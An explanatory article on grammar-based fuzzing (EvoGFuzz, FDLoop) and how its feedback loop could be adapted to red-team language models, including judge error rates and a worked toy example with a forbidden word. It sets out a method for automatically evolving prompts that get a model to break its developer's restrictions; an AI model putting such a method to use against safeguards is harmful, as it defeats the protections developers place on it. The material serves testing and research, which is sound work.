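# Evolving prompt grammars with fuzzing feedback to red-team language models, and what happens when a model judges success

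## Fuzzing, input grammars and red-teaming in brief

Fuzzing is a method of testing software in which one program, the fuzzer, automatically generates many inputs and runs the program under test on them to find failures. In red-teaming a language model, testers look for prompts that make the model produce output its developer wants to prevent. Both are searches through an enormous space of inputs for the rare ones that expose a fault, and some red-teamers have started to borrow methods from fuzzing. One method they could borrow is a loop in which the fuzzer builds inputs from a set of rules, checks which inputs had useful effects, and then changes how often it uses each rule.

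### What a fuzzer does

Fuzzing began by accident in the autumn of 1988, when the computer scientist Barton Miller was working from home over a telephone line during a thunderstorm. Noise on the line added garbage characters to what he typed, and ordinary Unix programs crashed on them. According to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), he made the problem a class project, and one team of students crashed between 25% and 33% of the utility programs they tried. *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (Miller, Zhang and Heymann, 2021) reports that updated versions of the same basic tools still made 9 of 74 utilities crash or hang on Linux, 15 of 78 on FreeBSD and 12 of 76 on macOS.

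Any test needs a way to tell whether the program behaved correctly, which testers call an oracle. The classic fuzzer uses a very crude one that counts a crash or a hang as a failure and anything else as a pass. This misses many errors. In an example from the University of Wisconsin-Madison textbook, a Java compiler that printed the Gettysburg Address in Latin and then exited normally would pass. But the check takes almost no effort, nobody has to specify the correct output, and the failures it reports are real.

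The harder problem is getting the inputs far enough into the program. Most programs begin with a parser, which checks whether the input has the expected form and splits it into pieces. Random characters seldom have that form, so a fuzzer that generates them tests the parser thoroughly but hardly tests the rest of the program. The Fuzzing Book, an online textbook, ran the Unix calculator `bc` on 100 random strings. Only 9 ran without an error message, and almost all the others ended in parse errors. The odds are far lower for a program that accepts only web addresses, because the string has to start with a prefix such as `http://`. With 96 possible characters in each position, the chance of producing those seven characters is 1 in 96⁷, or about 1 in 75 trillion, according to the book's *Mutation-Based Fuzzing* chapter.

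One remedy is to start from a valid input and make small random changes to it. In the same chapter's example, changing an `http` address into an `https` one takes about 11,000 tries on average, which a computer can do quickly. But random edits tend to break complicated formats. The other remedy is to give the fuzzer a description of valid inputs.

### Grammars, derivations and probabilities

An input grammar is a set of rules that says how valid inputs are built from parts. The Fuzzing Book's *Fuzzing with Grammars* has one for whole numbers that needs only three rules:

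```
<start>   →  <integer>
<integer> →  <digit> | <digit><integer>
<digit>   →  0 | 1 | … | 9
```

A name in angle brackets is a symbol still to be replaced, and the arrow points to what can replace it. The vertical bar separates alternatives, and the dots stand for the digits 2 to 8. An integer is therefore either a single digit or a digit followed by another integer. Because the second alternative contains `<integer>` again, the number can be arbitrarily long. The grammar is *context-free*, which means that the left side of every rule is a single symbol, so a rule applies wherever its symbol appears, regardless of the symbols around it.

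A derivation is the series of replacements that leads from the start symbol to a finished string. For the number 47 it runs:

```
<start>
<integer>
<digit><integer>
4<integer>
4<digit>
47
```

A derivation tree shows the same information as a diagram, with each symbol above the parts that replaced it. A fuzzer that replaces symbols with randomly chosen alternatives until no symbols remain will produce a valid number each time. With a somewhat larger grammar, it will produce valid arithmetic that gets past the parser in `bc`, so `bc` will start calculating.

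A probabilistic grammar adds to the plain grammar an indication of which valid inputs are worth trying. It gives each alternative of a rule a probability of being chosen, and the probabilities in each rule sum to 1. The probability of a derivation is the product of the probabilities of its choices. For example, if the two alternatives for `<integer>` get 0.5 each and the ten digits get 0.1 each, 47 has probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0025, or 1 in 400. Numbers from this grammar have two digits on average. Raising the probability of the longer alternative to 0.9 increases the average to ten digits without changing the set of numbers the grammar can produce.

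Someone can set these probabilities by hand, or, as The Fuzzing Book's *Probabilistic Grammar Fuzzing* explains, learn them from sample inputs. Pavese, Soremekun and colleagues (2018), in *Inputs from Hell*, give the rule for learning them, and it is just counting. Parse the samples, collect their derivation trees *T*, and for alternative *A*ᵢ of symbol *S* set

*p*ᵢ = (number of times *S* expands to *A*ᵢ in *T*) / (number of times *S* expands at all in *T*)

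If a symbol never occurs in the samples, its alternatives get equal shares.

If the only sample is 1234, its derivation expands `<integer>` four times, three times into the longer alternative and once into a lone digit, so the new probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. The digits 1 to 4 get 0.25 each, and the other six get zero. The grammar now produces numbers that average four digits and contain only the digits 1 to 4. Pavese and colleagues used this method to generate more inputs like a given sample. They also inverted the probabilities to get valid inputs as unlike the samples as possible, and some of these inputs crashed a JavaScript compiler.

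A fuzzer can apply the same arithmetic to its own output. It runs a batch of inputs, ranks them by a fitness score, selects the best, counts the rules used in those, and resets the probabilities from the counts. That last step is called relearning. For an ordinary program, the fitness score can come from exceptions, which are errors raised while the program runs, and from coverage, a record of which parts of the code an input ran. Relearning depends on the ranking because its only measure of an input's quality is whether the input was among the best.

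### Red-teaming a language model

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making weapons. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a jailbreak as a prompt-based attack by the model's own user that is meant to get around restrictions on the model's outputs, typically refusals. A tester usually starts with a harmful request that the target model (the model being red-teamed) would normally refuse, rewrites or wraps it in some way, sends the result and looks at the response.

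People first red-teamed language models by hand, and still do, but they can't think of every attack. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users provoked into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked that one. Writing tests by hand is also slow and expensive. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) argued in *GPTFUZZER*, which applied fuzzing to prompts, that hand-written tests cannot keep up with the number of models and new versions.

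Perez and colleagues had one language model write the test questions for another. The target was a chatbot with 280 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and a separately trained classifier judged whether its replies were offensive. The classifier flagged 18,444 replies to half a million generated questions, a rate of 3.7%. When they then trained the question-writing model with the classifier's score as its reward, the rate rose above 40%, but the questions became much less varied, and 78% of them contained the same word.

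Later systems have tended to replace free generation with a fixed set of structured changes to a prompt. The reason, according to *AdversaBench* (2026), is that such changes make it easier to tell why a prompt worked. A grammar should have the same advantage, since each prompt's derivation lists every choice that produced it.

### Why a judge decides

A crash shows that a program has failed, but a language model returns text, and someone or something has to decide whether that text is unsafe. A short program can do this in a few cases, such as Perez and colleagues' example of checking whether a reply contains a social security number. Mostly, though, the decision depends on what the text means, and responses can be more or less unsafe. The people who labelled responses for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used a scale from 1, an outright refusal, to 5, full compliance, and counted 3 and above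 as harmful. A level 3 response gives some relevant information but has significant caveats or gaps, and two careful readers could easily disagree about whether a response belongs at level 2 or 3.

There are too many responses for human readers to judge. One attack in that study makes up to 10,000 attempts for a single harmful request, while the entire study, with paid labellers helping, produced 6,642 human labels. Red-teamers therefore use a judge, meaning a model or classifier that decides whether a response counts as unsafe. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 39 used specific classifiers, 35 used language models as judges, 14 searched for refusal phrases, and only 13 used human annotation. Many papers combined methods.

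*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a judge's verdict from the true criterion of success, which is what an expert would conclude after applying the relevant policy to the response. People want to draw conclusions about the criterion, but their numbers come from the judge, and the two can differ. In an example from Wan and colleagues, a model asked for fake news writes a joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that it is false. A judge that searches for refusal phrases finds none and counts the response as a successful attack, although a human reader may well think it harmless.

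### Counting successes and errors

Red-teaming studies usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that count as producing an unsafe response. Some studies report it per request instead, counting a request as broken if any of many attempts on it succeeds. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the rate per attempt is 1%, but the rate per request after 100 attempts is about 63%.

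Wan and colleagues ran one automated attack on two models from Meta's Llama family and collected 1,040 responses. The first author labelled them all by hand, and several judges scored the same set. The counts below, for the widely used safety classifier Llama Guard 3, show how a judge's errors enter the results.

| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human label: unsafe | 45 | 3 | 48 |
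| Human label: safe | 20 | 972 | 992 |
| Total | 65 | 975 | 1,040 |

The attack success rate is 65/1,040, or 6.3%, by the judge's labels and 48/1,040, or 4.6%, by the human labels. The *true-positive rate* is the share of unsafe responses that the judge catches, here 45/48, or 94%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless responses that it calls unsafe, here 20/992, or 2.0%. *Precision* is the share of judge-positives (responses the judge calls unsafe) that are unsafe, here 45/65, or 69%. These calculations assume the human labels are correct, but the labels come from one person, and Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point rather than ground truth.

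A false-positive rate of 2% sounds excellent, and yet 31% of the judge-positives are wrong. Both figures are right. Harmless responses outnumber unsafe ones by about 20 to 1 in this sample, so even a small share of them makes a large pile next to the real successes. If π is the true share of unsafe responses, *t* the true-positive rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = π*t* / (π*t* + (1 − π)*f*)

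If the same judge kept its two error rates on a better-defended model, where only 1 response in 1,000 was actually unsafe, its precision would fall below 5%. A search starts in roughly this situation, when hardly any prompts work yet.

The attack success rate can hide this completely. Another judge in the same comparison, a language model that rated harm from 1 to 5, missed 16 of the 48 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 16 harmless ones. The errors cancelled, so its attack success rate was 4.6%, the same as the human figure, even though a third of the responses it flagged were harmless. The judge estimated the overall rate well on this sample, but a search also needs accurate judgments of individual responses because it has to select individual prompts and build on them.

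The grammar-learning loop comes from a setting where this problem barely arises. A computer can record whether a program crashed and which parts of its code ran with little computation, and it almost never gets them wrong. A judge's verdict requires a second model to read the whole response, and it can be wrong about a third of the time on the responses that the loop would select. Relearning would count the rules behind the 20 false alarms in the table just as it counts the rules behind the 45 real successes, and both would shape the next batch of prompts. The question is when a prompt grammar learned from a judge describes the target model's weaknesses and when it describes the judge's mistakes.

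## How a fuzzer learns a grammar from exceptions and coverage

When a grammar's probabilities come from counting how often each rule is used in a set of samples, the grammar produces inputs similar to those samples, so the choice of samples determines what the fuzzer will test. Pavese and colleagues began with ordinary files and counted once. Later researchers instead used the fuzzer's own most successful inputs, and repeated the count as the fuzzer produced new ones.

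### Counting, and counting backwards

To invert a grammar, Pavese and colleagues replace the count *w* of each alternative with 1/*w* and rescale the results to sum to 1. In the sample number 1234, the two alternatives of `<integer>` have counts of 3 and 1, which become weights of 1/3 and 1. These rescale to 0.25 and 0.75, the reverse of the learned probabilities. The digits 1 to 4 occur once each, and the other six don't occur. Since 1/0 is infinite, those six each get a probability of 1/6, and the digits 1 to 4 get 0. The inverted grammar therefore mostly produces single digits like 7 or 0.

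Inversion can also produce a grammar whose expansion never ends. In the paper's arithmetic example, the sample contains no subtraction, so the inverted grammar always expands an expression into another expression minus a term. The generator therefore counts its expansions and, past a set limit, completes every open symbol by the shortest route. This keeps the inputs finite, but they no longer exactly follow the learned probabilities.

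A more serious limitation is that the counts ignore context. If a plus sign is common outside parentheses and rare inside them, the learned grammar still gives it the same probability in both places. The counts also lose order and repetition. The grammar can record that a failing input used certain parts often, but not that it failed because two of them appeared together.

In the later journal version, Pavese and colleagues tried learning from failures. They ran 10,853 files from GitHub through programs that read JSON (a common data format), JavaScript or CSS, counting a crash whenever a program exited with an error status, and found 15 different exceptions. For each exception, they learned a grammar from at most five of the files that had caused it, then generated 100,000 new files. The new files reproduced all 15 exceptions. Files from inverted versions of the same grammars reproduced 5,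 and files from a grammar with equal probabilities reproduced none.

So a handful of failing inputs can be enough to carry a failure over into new ones, though the failure is often rare in them. On average, 18% of the new files triggered the intended exception, against 6% of the GitHub files, but two exceptions that occurred on every generated file raise that average. The median was 0.7%, and for 8 of the 15 exceptions, the new files failed less often than the GitHub files had. The inverted grammars also averaged 18%, because the same two exceptions occurred on all of their files too. The equal-probability grammar was a weak baseline, since it never triggered even an error that 53% of the GitHub scripts had triggered. The loss of context is a likely reason for the low rates, because a failure that needs a particular arrangement of parts will be rare when the generator gets only the quantities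 right.

### EvoGFuzz

Eberlein, Noller and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Grammar-Based Fuzzing*, built the loop. Their fuzzer, EvoGFuzz, learns its first probabilities from sample files, exactly as above, and then repeats six steps:

1. Generate 100 files from the current grammar.
2. Run the program under test on each file and record whether it throws an exception.
3. Compute each file's fitness.
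4. Select about 15 files, mostly from the top of the ranking.
5. Relearn the probabilities from the selected files.
6. Mutate the probabilities of one rule at random, and return to step 1.

EvoGFuzz saves the files that triggered exceptions, because they are the result the tester wants. It passes only the grammar's probabilities to the next generation, whereas most evolutionary methods would edit or recombine the files themselves to make the next batch.

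The fitness has two parts. The structural score rewards complexity, on the assumption that nested loops and nested data are more likely to break a parser than simple files are:

ratio(*x*) = expansions(*x*) / (λ × length(*x*))

structure(*x*) = ratio(*x*) × expansions(*x*)

Here expansions(*x*) is the number of times the generator replaced a symbol while building file *x*, and length(*x*) is the number of characters. The constant λ adjusts for the format, and Eberlein and colleagues set it to 1.5 for JSON and 2.0 for JavaScript and CSS. The score counts expansions because length alone would favor a rule that produces a long word like `false` over a rule that opens a new level of nesting. A 100-character JSON file scores 16.7 if it took 50 expansions to build and 66.7 if it took 100, so doubling the expansions at the same length quadruples the score.

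The feedback score is much blunter:

feedback(*x*) = ∞ if *x* triggers any exception, and 0 otherwise

fitness(*x*) = feedback(*x*) + structure(*x*)

Any file that triggers an exception outranks every file that doesn't. But infinity plus 17 equals infinity plus 67, so all the files that trigger exceptions tie for first place, whether they expose a new fault or repeat an exception for the thousandth time.

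EvoGFuzz first selects the top 5% of files, or 5 out of 100. It then runs ten tournaments among the rest, each of which draws ten files at random and selects the fittest. The best of the remaining 95 files has about a two-in-three chance of appearing in at least one tournament, and a mediocre file can be selected if its opponents are worse. This keeps the selected files from being too similar.

Relearning then applies the counting formula to all the selected files together. The formula counts expansions, not files, so a file with 1,000 expansions has as much influence as ten files with 100 each. Since the structural score also favours files with many expansions, one very large file can supply most of the next grammar.

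The mutation step repairs a weakness of counting. An alternative that no selected file used gets probability zero. The grammar will then never produce it, so no later file can use it either, and its probability stays at zero for good. To prevent this, EvoGFuzz picks one rule at random in each generation, draws a random number *r*ᵢ greater than 0 and at most 1 for each of its *n* alternatives, and sets

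*p*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ / (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ)

If a rule has two alternatives with probabilities 1 and 0, and the random numbers are 0.2 and 0.6, the new probabilities are 0.25 and 0.75. The formula ignores the old values, so mutation discards what the fuzzer had learned about that rule. The other rules keep their learned probabilities.

This procedure does not use coverage. Eberlein and colleagues recorded which lines of each program ran, but used this record only to compare fuzzers afterwards.

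### What the loop gained

Eberlein and colleagues compared their fuzzer with that of Pavese and colleagues, which keeps generating files from the first grammar without changing it. Both fuzzers started from the same sample files and did 30 ten-minute runs on each of ten programs: eight JSON parsers, the JavaScript engine Rhino and a CSS validator.

EvoGFuzz reached higher median coverage than the fixed grammar on all ten programs, with relative gains from 1% (the JSON parser Pojo) to 48% (Rhino). On Rhino, median coverage after ten minutes rose from 9.4% of lines to 13.9%, so most of the engine remained untested either way. After an hour, it was 10.2% with the fixed grammar and 16.1% with EvoGFuzz. On most of the JSON parsers, the fixed grammar stopped reaching new lines after about 10 seconds, while EvoGFuzz kept finding some for up to 450 seconds. EvoGFuzz ran fewer files because scoring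 and relearning take time. In ten minutes it ran between 1,000 files (the CSS validator) and 14,200 (the parser json-simple), or 10 to 142 rounds of learning at 100 files per generation.

EvoGFuzz also triggered 11 exception types, counted separately for each program, against 6 for the fixed grammar. The six were all among the 11. These are the other five:

| Program | Exception | Runs in which EvoGFuzz triggered it |
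|---|---|---|
| ARGO (JSON) | InvalidSyntaxException | 30 of 30 |
| Pojo (JSON) | NumberFormatException | 22 of 30 |
| JsonToJava (JSON) | NumberFormatException | 6 of 30 |
| Rhino (JavaScript) | IllegalStateException | 26 of 30 |
| Rhino (JavaScript) | TimeoutException | 15 of 30 |

Five of the ten programs never threw an exception. On those five, the feedback score was zero for every file, so only the structural score distinguished the files. Coverage still rose by 8% to 18%, so a good part of EvoGFuzz's advantage must come from its preference for complex files and from mutation. The study did not measure how much the exception feedback contributes on the other five programs by turning it off. This gap matters to anyone who wants to apply the method to another kind of target, because the structural score needs no feedback from the target.

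### Steering by coverage as well

Kirschner and Soremekun (2025), in *Directed Grammar-Based Test Generation*, put coverage into the fitness itself. Their fuzzer, FDLoop, takes four measurements, scales each to lie between 0 and 1, and adds them up with weights:

*F* = μ₁*x*₁ + μ₂*x*₂ + μ₃*x*₃ + μ₄*x*₄

- *x*₁ = (*a*/*a*ₘₐₓ) / (1 + *a*/*a*ₘₐₓ), where *a* is the number of input-to-code mappings and *a*ₘₐₓ is a rough maximum from trial runs
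- *x*₂ = *b* / (number of functions in the program), where *b* is the number of functions covered
- *x*₃ = *c* / (time limit), where *c* is the run time
- *x*₄ = (0.1*d* + 0.9*e*) / (number of inputs in the run), where *d* counts exceptions and *e* counts distinct exception types

The fuzzer pairs every feature of an input with every function that ran, and each pair is a mapping. A feature is a grammar rule or a chain of nested rules. An input with ten features that causes two functions to run therefore yields 20 mappings. A mapping does not show that the feature caused the function to run, but the fuzzer still rewards inputs that reach the same code with different structures.

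A developer chooses the goal by setting the weights. To pursue one goal, FDLoop gives it a weight of 10 and the others 1. To pursue all four, it gives them equal weights, and to ignore one, it sets that weight to 0. Unlike EvoGFuzz's infinite score, these weights allow trade-offs. If each run contains one input and coverage has the weight of 10, the first exception of a new type counts as much as covering another 10% of the program's functions. In the last formula, the first exception of a type adds 1 to the numerator, and a repeat adds only 0.1.

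Kirschner and Soremekun explain the method with a small function that is supposed to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In outline (the `%` sign stands for the remainder after division):

```
euclid(x, y):
    if x == 0:      return 1
    if x < y:       swap x and y
    if x % y == 0:  return y
    return euclid(y, x % y)
```

If *y* is 0 and *x* is not, the function divides by zero and throws an exception. What the search finds depends on the goal:

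| Source of the inputs | Values of (*x*, *y*) | Coverage | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight seed inputs | (36, 20), (1, 40), (56, 19) and five others | 82% | 0 |
| FDLoop, maximizing coverage | (0, 4149), (3, 79), (10, 5), (11, 7) | 100% | 0 |
| FDLoop, maximizing exceptions | (1, 0), (39, 0), (12424, 0), (2, 0) | 18% | 4 |

The inputs that cover the whole function miss the bug, and those that trigger it every time leave most of the function untested. Coverage is useful for finding unexplored code but poor at detecting failures, because it records only that the line with the division ran, not whether it ran with every value that matters.

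### Relearning from a single input

FDLoop generates a few inputs from its grammar and makes a mutated copy of each, either by changing individual characters or by swapping parts of the derivation tree. It runs all of them, picks the input with the highest fitness, and relearns the whole grammar from that input alone. It then picks a rule at random and makes its alternatives equally likely, which serves the same purpose as mutation in EvoGFuzz.

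The `euclid()` example shows one such step in numbers. The starting grammar produces a single-digit argument with probability 0.04, and that digit is 0 with probability 0.09. The second argument is therefore 0 in 0.04 × 0.09 = 0.0036 of the inputs, or about 1 in 280. In the illustration, FDLoop generates `euclid(21,4)`, and a random change to one bit of the character 4 turns it into a 0. The new input, `euclid(21,0)`, triggers the exception, gets the highest fitness and becomes the only sample for the next grammar.

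Applying the counting formula to this input raises the probability of a single-digit argument to 0.5, because one of its two arguments is a single digit. The rule for such digits produced both the 0 and the final 1 of 21, so the probability of a 0 also rises to 0.5. The second argument will therefore be 0 in a quarter of the next inputs. The exception also requires a nonzero first argument, so about 19% of the next inputs (0.75 × 0.25) will trigger it, up from less than 0.4% before this step.

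The same step removes the digits 3 to 9 and all numbers with more than two digits. Until a mutation widens the grammar again, it can produce only nine integers: 0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12, 20, 21 and 22.

That tradeoff is good if the exception is real. A false report would narrow the search just as sharply around an input that triggers no bug. FDLoop learns from that input alone and discards the previous grammar, so only the mutation step or a better input in the next generation could correct the mistake. EvoGFuzz has some protection because it counts rules across about 15 files. A program's runtime almost never reports a division by zero that did not happen, so relearning from the single best input is reasonable when fuzzing programs. It would be reckless with a judge like Llama Guard 3 in the example from Wan and colleagues, where 31% of judge-positives were harmless. If the top-ranked input were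 a random draw from those judge-positives, about three grammars in ten would be learned entirely from a false alarm.

### How well FDLoop works

The main evaluation covered 20 programs: 13 for JSON, 5 for CSS and 2 for JavaScript. For each program, FDLoop generated five inputs in each of 50 generations, and Kirschner and Soremekun compared the results with those from the 500 GitHub files that had supplied the first grammar. When the goal was to trigger exceptions, FDLoop triggered 2,020 exceptions of 40 types, while the GitHub files triggered 1,069 of 15 types. Both differences were statistically significant.

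When the goal was coverage, FDLoop averaged 59.9% and the GitHub files 56.7%, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.43). The GitHub files covered more of both JavaScript programs. Scripts written by people define variables before using them, which a context-free grammar can't enforce. In a separate comparison on ten programs, the GitHub files also triggered 13 exceptions that FDLoop and the other fuzzers all missed.

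On those ten programs, which came from the EvoGFuzz study, FDLoop triggered 937 exceptions of 14 types, and EvoGFuzz triggered 575 of 7 types. Kirschner and Soremekun describe FDLoop as twice as effective at finding exception types, which is true of the totals, but the difference across programs was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.24 for exceptions and 0.17 for types). Such totals also depend heavily on chance. When Kirschner and Soremekun ran FDLoop on four programs with five different random seeds, the number of exceptions ranged from 388 to 533. FDLoop took about twice as long as EvoGFuzz on those four programs (10 hours 42 minutes against 5 hours 18 minutes). The evidence that richer feedback improves on EvoGFuzz's simple rule is promising but not conclusive.

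Two of the smaller experiments say more about how such loops behave. One varied the number of generations on the same four programs:

| Generations | Exceptions | Exception types |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 4 |
| 25 | 192 | 6 |
| 50 | 461 | 7 |
| 100 | 990 | 7 |
| 200 | 1,958 | 7 |

After 50 generations the loop found no new types of exception, but it kept triggering known ones, so the total count grew in step with the number of inputs. The total alone would therefore be a misleading measure of the search's progress. The repeats continued even though the fitness formula gives a repeat only a tenth of the credit.

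The other experiment removed the grammar mutation. In the runs aimed at exceptions, total exceptions rose from 483 to 576, but the number of exception types stayed at 5. In the runs aimed at coverage, coverage fell from 34.3% to 31.4%. Mutation uses some inputs that could have repeated a known failure, but it lets the fuzzer explore more of the program.

### Keeping the parts instead of the probabilities

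Other fuzzers combine grammars with coverage but learn no probabilities. *NAUTILUS* (Aschermann, Jauernig and colleagues, 2019) starts with 1,000 random derivation trees and keeps each one that reaches new code. It shrinks the kept trees, then makes new inputs by replacing branches or moving them between trees. It found 13 bugs in four language interpreters. *Grammar-Aware Coverage-Guided Fuzzing with Grammarinator and AFL++* (Hodován and Kiss, 2026) extends the idea with a shared store of branches from every input that proved interesting, and draws rare branches more often than common ones. In 48-hour tests on the JavaScript engine JerryScript, its fuzzer reached more code and found more distinct crashes than four others. Two of the four produced more crashes in total, but many came from the same faults.

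A stored branch preserves an arrangement that once worked, which counting does not record. However, a store of branches is harder to read than a list of probabilities, where a tester can see which alternatives a learned grammar is most likely to produce.

All these methods still need somebody to write the grammar. Pavese and colleagues estimate that this takes one or two days if the program already has a formal grammar, and up to several weeks if it doesn't. *ELFUZZ* (Chen, Dolan-Gavitt and Lin, 2025) avoids this work by having a language model repeatedly rewrite small Python programs that generate test inputs. In each of 50 rounds, the model produces 200 variants, and the system keeps the 10 that together cover the most code. The system compares which lines the generators cover, as well as how many, because two generators with the same count are both worth keeping if they reach different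 parts of the program. In a 14-day test on cvc5, a program that solves logical constraints, the inputs led to five previously unknown bugs. The language model only writes the generators. The system still selects them by ordinary code coverage, which is easy to check by running an input again.

### When is an exception a defect?

Pavese and colleagues write that failures from this kind of testing are never false alarms, because the fuzzer gives the whole program an input that a user could also give it. Tools that call a program's internal functions directly can cause crashes that no legal input would cause, and a developer may fairly ignore those.

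But this shows only that the event can happen, and somebody still has to decide whether it should. The five exceptions that only EvoGFuzz triggered include InvalidSyntaxException, which ARGO uses to report that its input is not valid JSON. If the input was valid, ARGO has a bug. If the grammar allowed something that the JSON standard forbids, ARGO behaved correctly and the mistake is in the grammar. The exception is the same in both cases. In the journal experiments of Pavese and colleagues, about 2% of the GitHub files also caused it, and some of those files may have been invalid.

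The timeout in Rhino is just as ambiguous. It may come from a fault that makes the engine hang, but a JavaScript grammar can also produce an endless loop, which a correct engine runs until something stops it. Eberlein and colleagues count all 11 exception types as defects without distinguishing these cases.

This affects the search as well as the final tally. EvoGFuzz triggered the syntax exception in all 30 of its runs on ARGO, and each file that triggered it received infinite fitness. If those files were invalid, the fuzzer spent part of every run learning to write JSON that a working parser rejects. The mistake would then be treating the exception as a success, since the runtime reported it accurately.

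Other counts also shrink on inspection. Pavese and colleagues found 14 exceptions with grammars learned from ordinary samples, six of which matched problems that developers had already treated as severe bugs. Kirschner and Soremekun list seven bugs from their experiments, compared with 40 exception types in the main table. The remaining exceptions aren't necessarily harmless, since they may not have been investigated, but we can't assume that each one is a separate bug.

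Software testers often have no good *oracle*, or way to tell a program's correct behaviour from its errors. They call this the *test-oracle problem*. Elaine Weyuker described it in 1982 in *On Testing Non-testable Programs*. For some programs nobody knows the right output, and for others it is too hard to work out in practice. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), Barr, Harman and colleagues call a crash an *implicit* oracle because it applies to almost any program without a description of what that program should do. They also note that behaviour abnormal in one system can be normal in another.

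Kirschner and Soremekun suggest repairing the `euclid()` function by extending its first condition so that it also returns 1 when *y* is 0. This removes the exception, so a fuzzer whose implicit oracle checks only for exceptions will pass the function. But by the usual mathematical convention the greatest common divisor of 39 and 0 is 39, so the repaired function gives a wrong answer. Whether that matters depends on the specification. Their paper describes the function as taking two positive integers. On a strict reading, 0 is not a permitted input, and even the original crash may not be a defect. A fuzzer can find such wrong answers only if it has another source for the correct ones. Hodován and Kiss state the same condition when they list incorrect outputs among the things fuzzing can detect.

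Fuzzing works in practice because a person can settle these questions once for a whole group of failures. Every InvalidSyntaxException has the same name, and the runtime reports where in the code it arose. A tester can examine a few examples, decide that they are proper rejections, and exclude that exception from the fitness before the next run. Eleven exception types are few enough to review this way, even when thousands of files triggered them. A judge-positive from a language model has no such name. Two flagged responses may share only the verdict, so a tester who wants to know whether both are really unsafe has to read both.

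## Writing a grammar for prompts and running it against a model

Suppose the target is a language model assistant, and its developer has told it never to say the word "umbrella", whatever the user asks. A reply fails if it contains that word, so a one-line program can check for failure and nobody has to interpret the reply. The Purple Problem, a test case for jailbreak defences, also uses a forbidden word. Saying "umbrella" is harmless, but a red-teamer would run the same loop on a serious target, with a judge in place of the word check.

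### Four slots and 36 prompts

A small grammar for this target could look like this:

```
<start>   →  <setting> <request> <tone> <format>
<setting> →  I run a small shop. | I am planning a school trip.
<request> →  What do people carry when it rains?
          |  Describe a wet street.
          |  What should I pack for April?
<tone>    →  Please be formal. | Please be playful.
<format>  →  Answer with a list. | Answer with a short poem.
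          |  Answer in one sentence.
```

No rule contains the forbidden word, so the search tests whether the assistant brings it up unprompted, which is a different failure from repeating a word the user has just typed. The search can only find the kinds of failure that the grammar's rules allow.

No symbol can lead back to itself, so the grammar describes a finite list of 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 36 prompts, and a sensible tester would try them all. Learning probabilities becomes worthwhile when the list is too long for that, as with ten slots of ten alternatives each, which would give 10 billion prompts.

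EvoGFuzz learns its starting probabilities from sample files. A red-teamer could do the same with a collection of prompts that worked, but the search would then begin close to known attacks. Without a collection, the neutral choice is to start with equal probabilities, 1/2 for each setting and tone and 1/3 for each request and format.

### One generation by hand

The tester draws eight prompts from the grammar and sends each to the assistant five times. With invented counts, the results might be:

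| | Setting | Request | Tone | Format | Replies with the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | shop | carry | formal | list | 4 of 5 |
| 2 | trip | carry | playful | poem | 0 of 5 |
| 3 | shop | street | playful | poem | 3 of 5 |
| 4 | trip | pack | formal | list | 1 of 5 |
| 5 | shop | street | formal | list | 0 of 5 |
| 6 | trip | carry | playful | list | 3 of 5 |
| 7 | shop | pack | formal | sentence | 0 of 5 |
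| 8 | trip | street | playful | poem | 2 of 5 |

EvoGFuzz gives infinite fitness to any input that triggers an exception. Here that would rank prompt 4, which worked once, level with prompt 1, which worked four times. The share of replies that contain the word is a better fitness. If the tester selects the best half, prompts 1, 3, 6 and 8 go forward, and counting their rules gives the new probabilities:

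| Slot | Alternative | Old probability | Uses in selected prompts | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | shop | 0.50 | 2 | 0.50 |
| | trip | 0.50 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Request | carry | 0.33 | 2 | 0.50 |
| | street | 0.33 | 2 | 0.50 |
| | pack | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tone | formal | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 |
| | playful | 0.50 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Format | list | 0.33 | 2 | 0.50 |
| | poem | 0.33 | 2 | 0.50 |
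| | sentence | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

The probabilities of two alternatives have dropped to zero on very little evidence. The one-sentence format appeared in only one prompt, and the packing question appeared in two, one of which worked once. Mutation can restore either alternative only if it happens to pick the right rule. Adding 1 to every count before dividing is a gentler fix, and would give the one-sentence format a probability of 1/7.

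The shift towards a playful tone may well be due to chance. Half of the eight prompts were formal and half playful, and picking four at random would give a split of at least 3 to 1 almost half the time (34 of the 70 possible selections).

### Slots that depend on each other

In the results above, the question about what people carry works with a list and fails with a poem, while the street description does the opposite. A context-free grammar fills each slot independently, so the new probabilities can't record which pairs work. Half of the next prompts will use one of the two working pairs, up from 2 in 9 at the start, and the other half will mostly repeat pairs that have already failed.

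More generations won't fix this. Suppose only these two requests and two formats remain, and the grammar chooses the carrying question with probability *a* and the list with probability *b*. The share of prompts with a working pair is then

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

This reaches 1 only if *a* and *b* are both 1 or both 0, so the loop can improve only by dropping one of the two weaknesses it has found.

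The tester can keep both by tying the slots together:

```
<task> →  What do people carry when it rains? <carry-format>
       |  Describe a wet street. <street-format>
       |  What should I pack for April? <pack-format>
```

The three format symbols offer the same alternatives but have separate probabilities. The grammar is still context-free. Relearning from the same four prompts would now give the list a probability of 1 after the carrying question and the poem a probability of 1 after the street description, so every new prompt would use a working pair before mutation.

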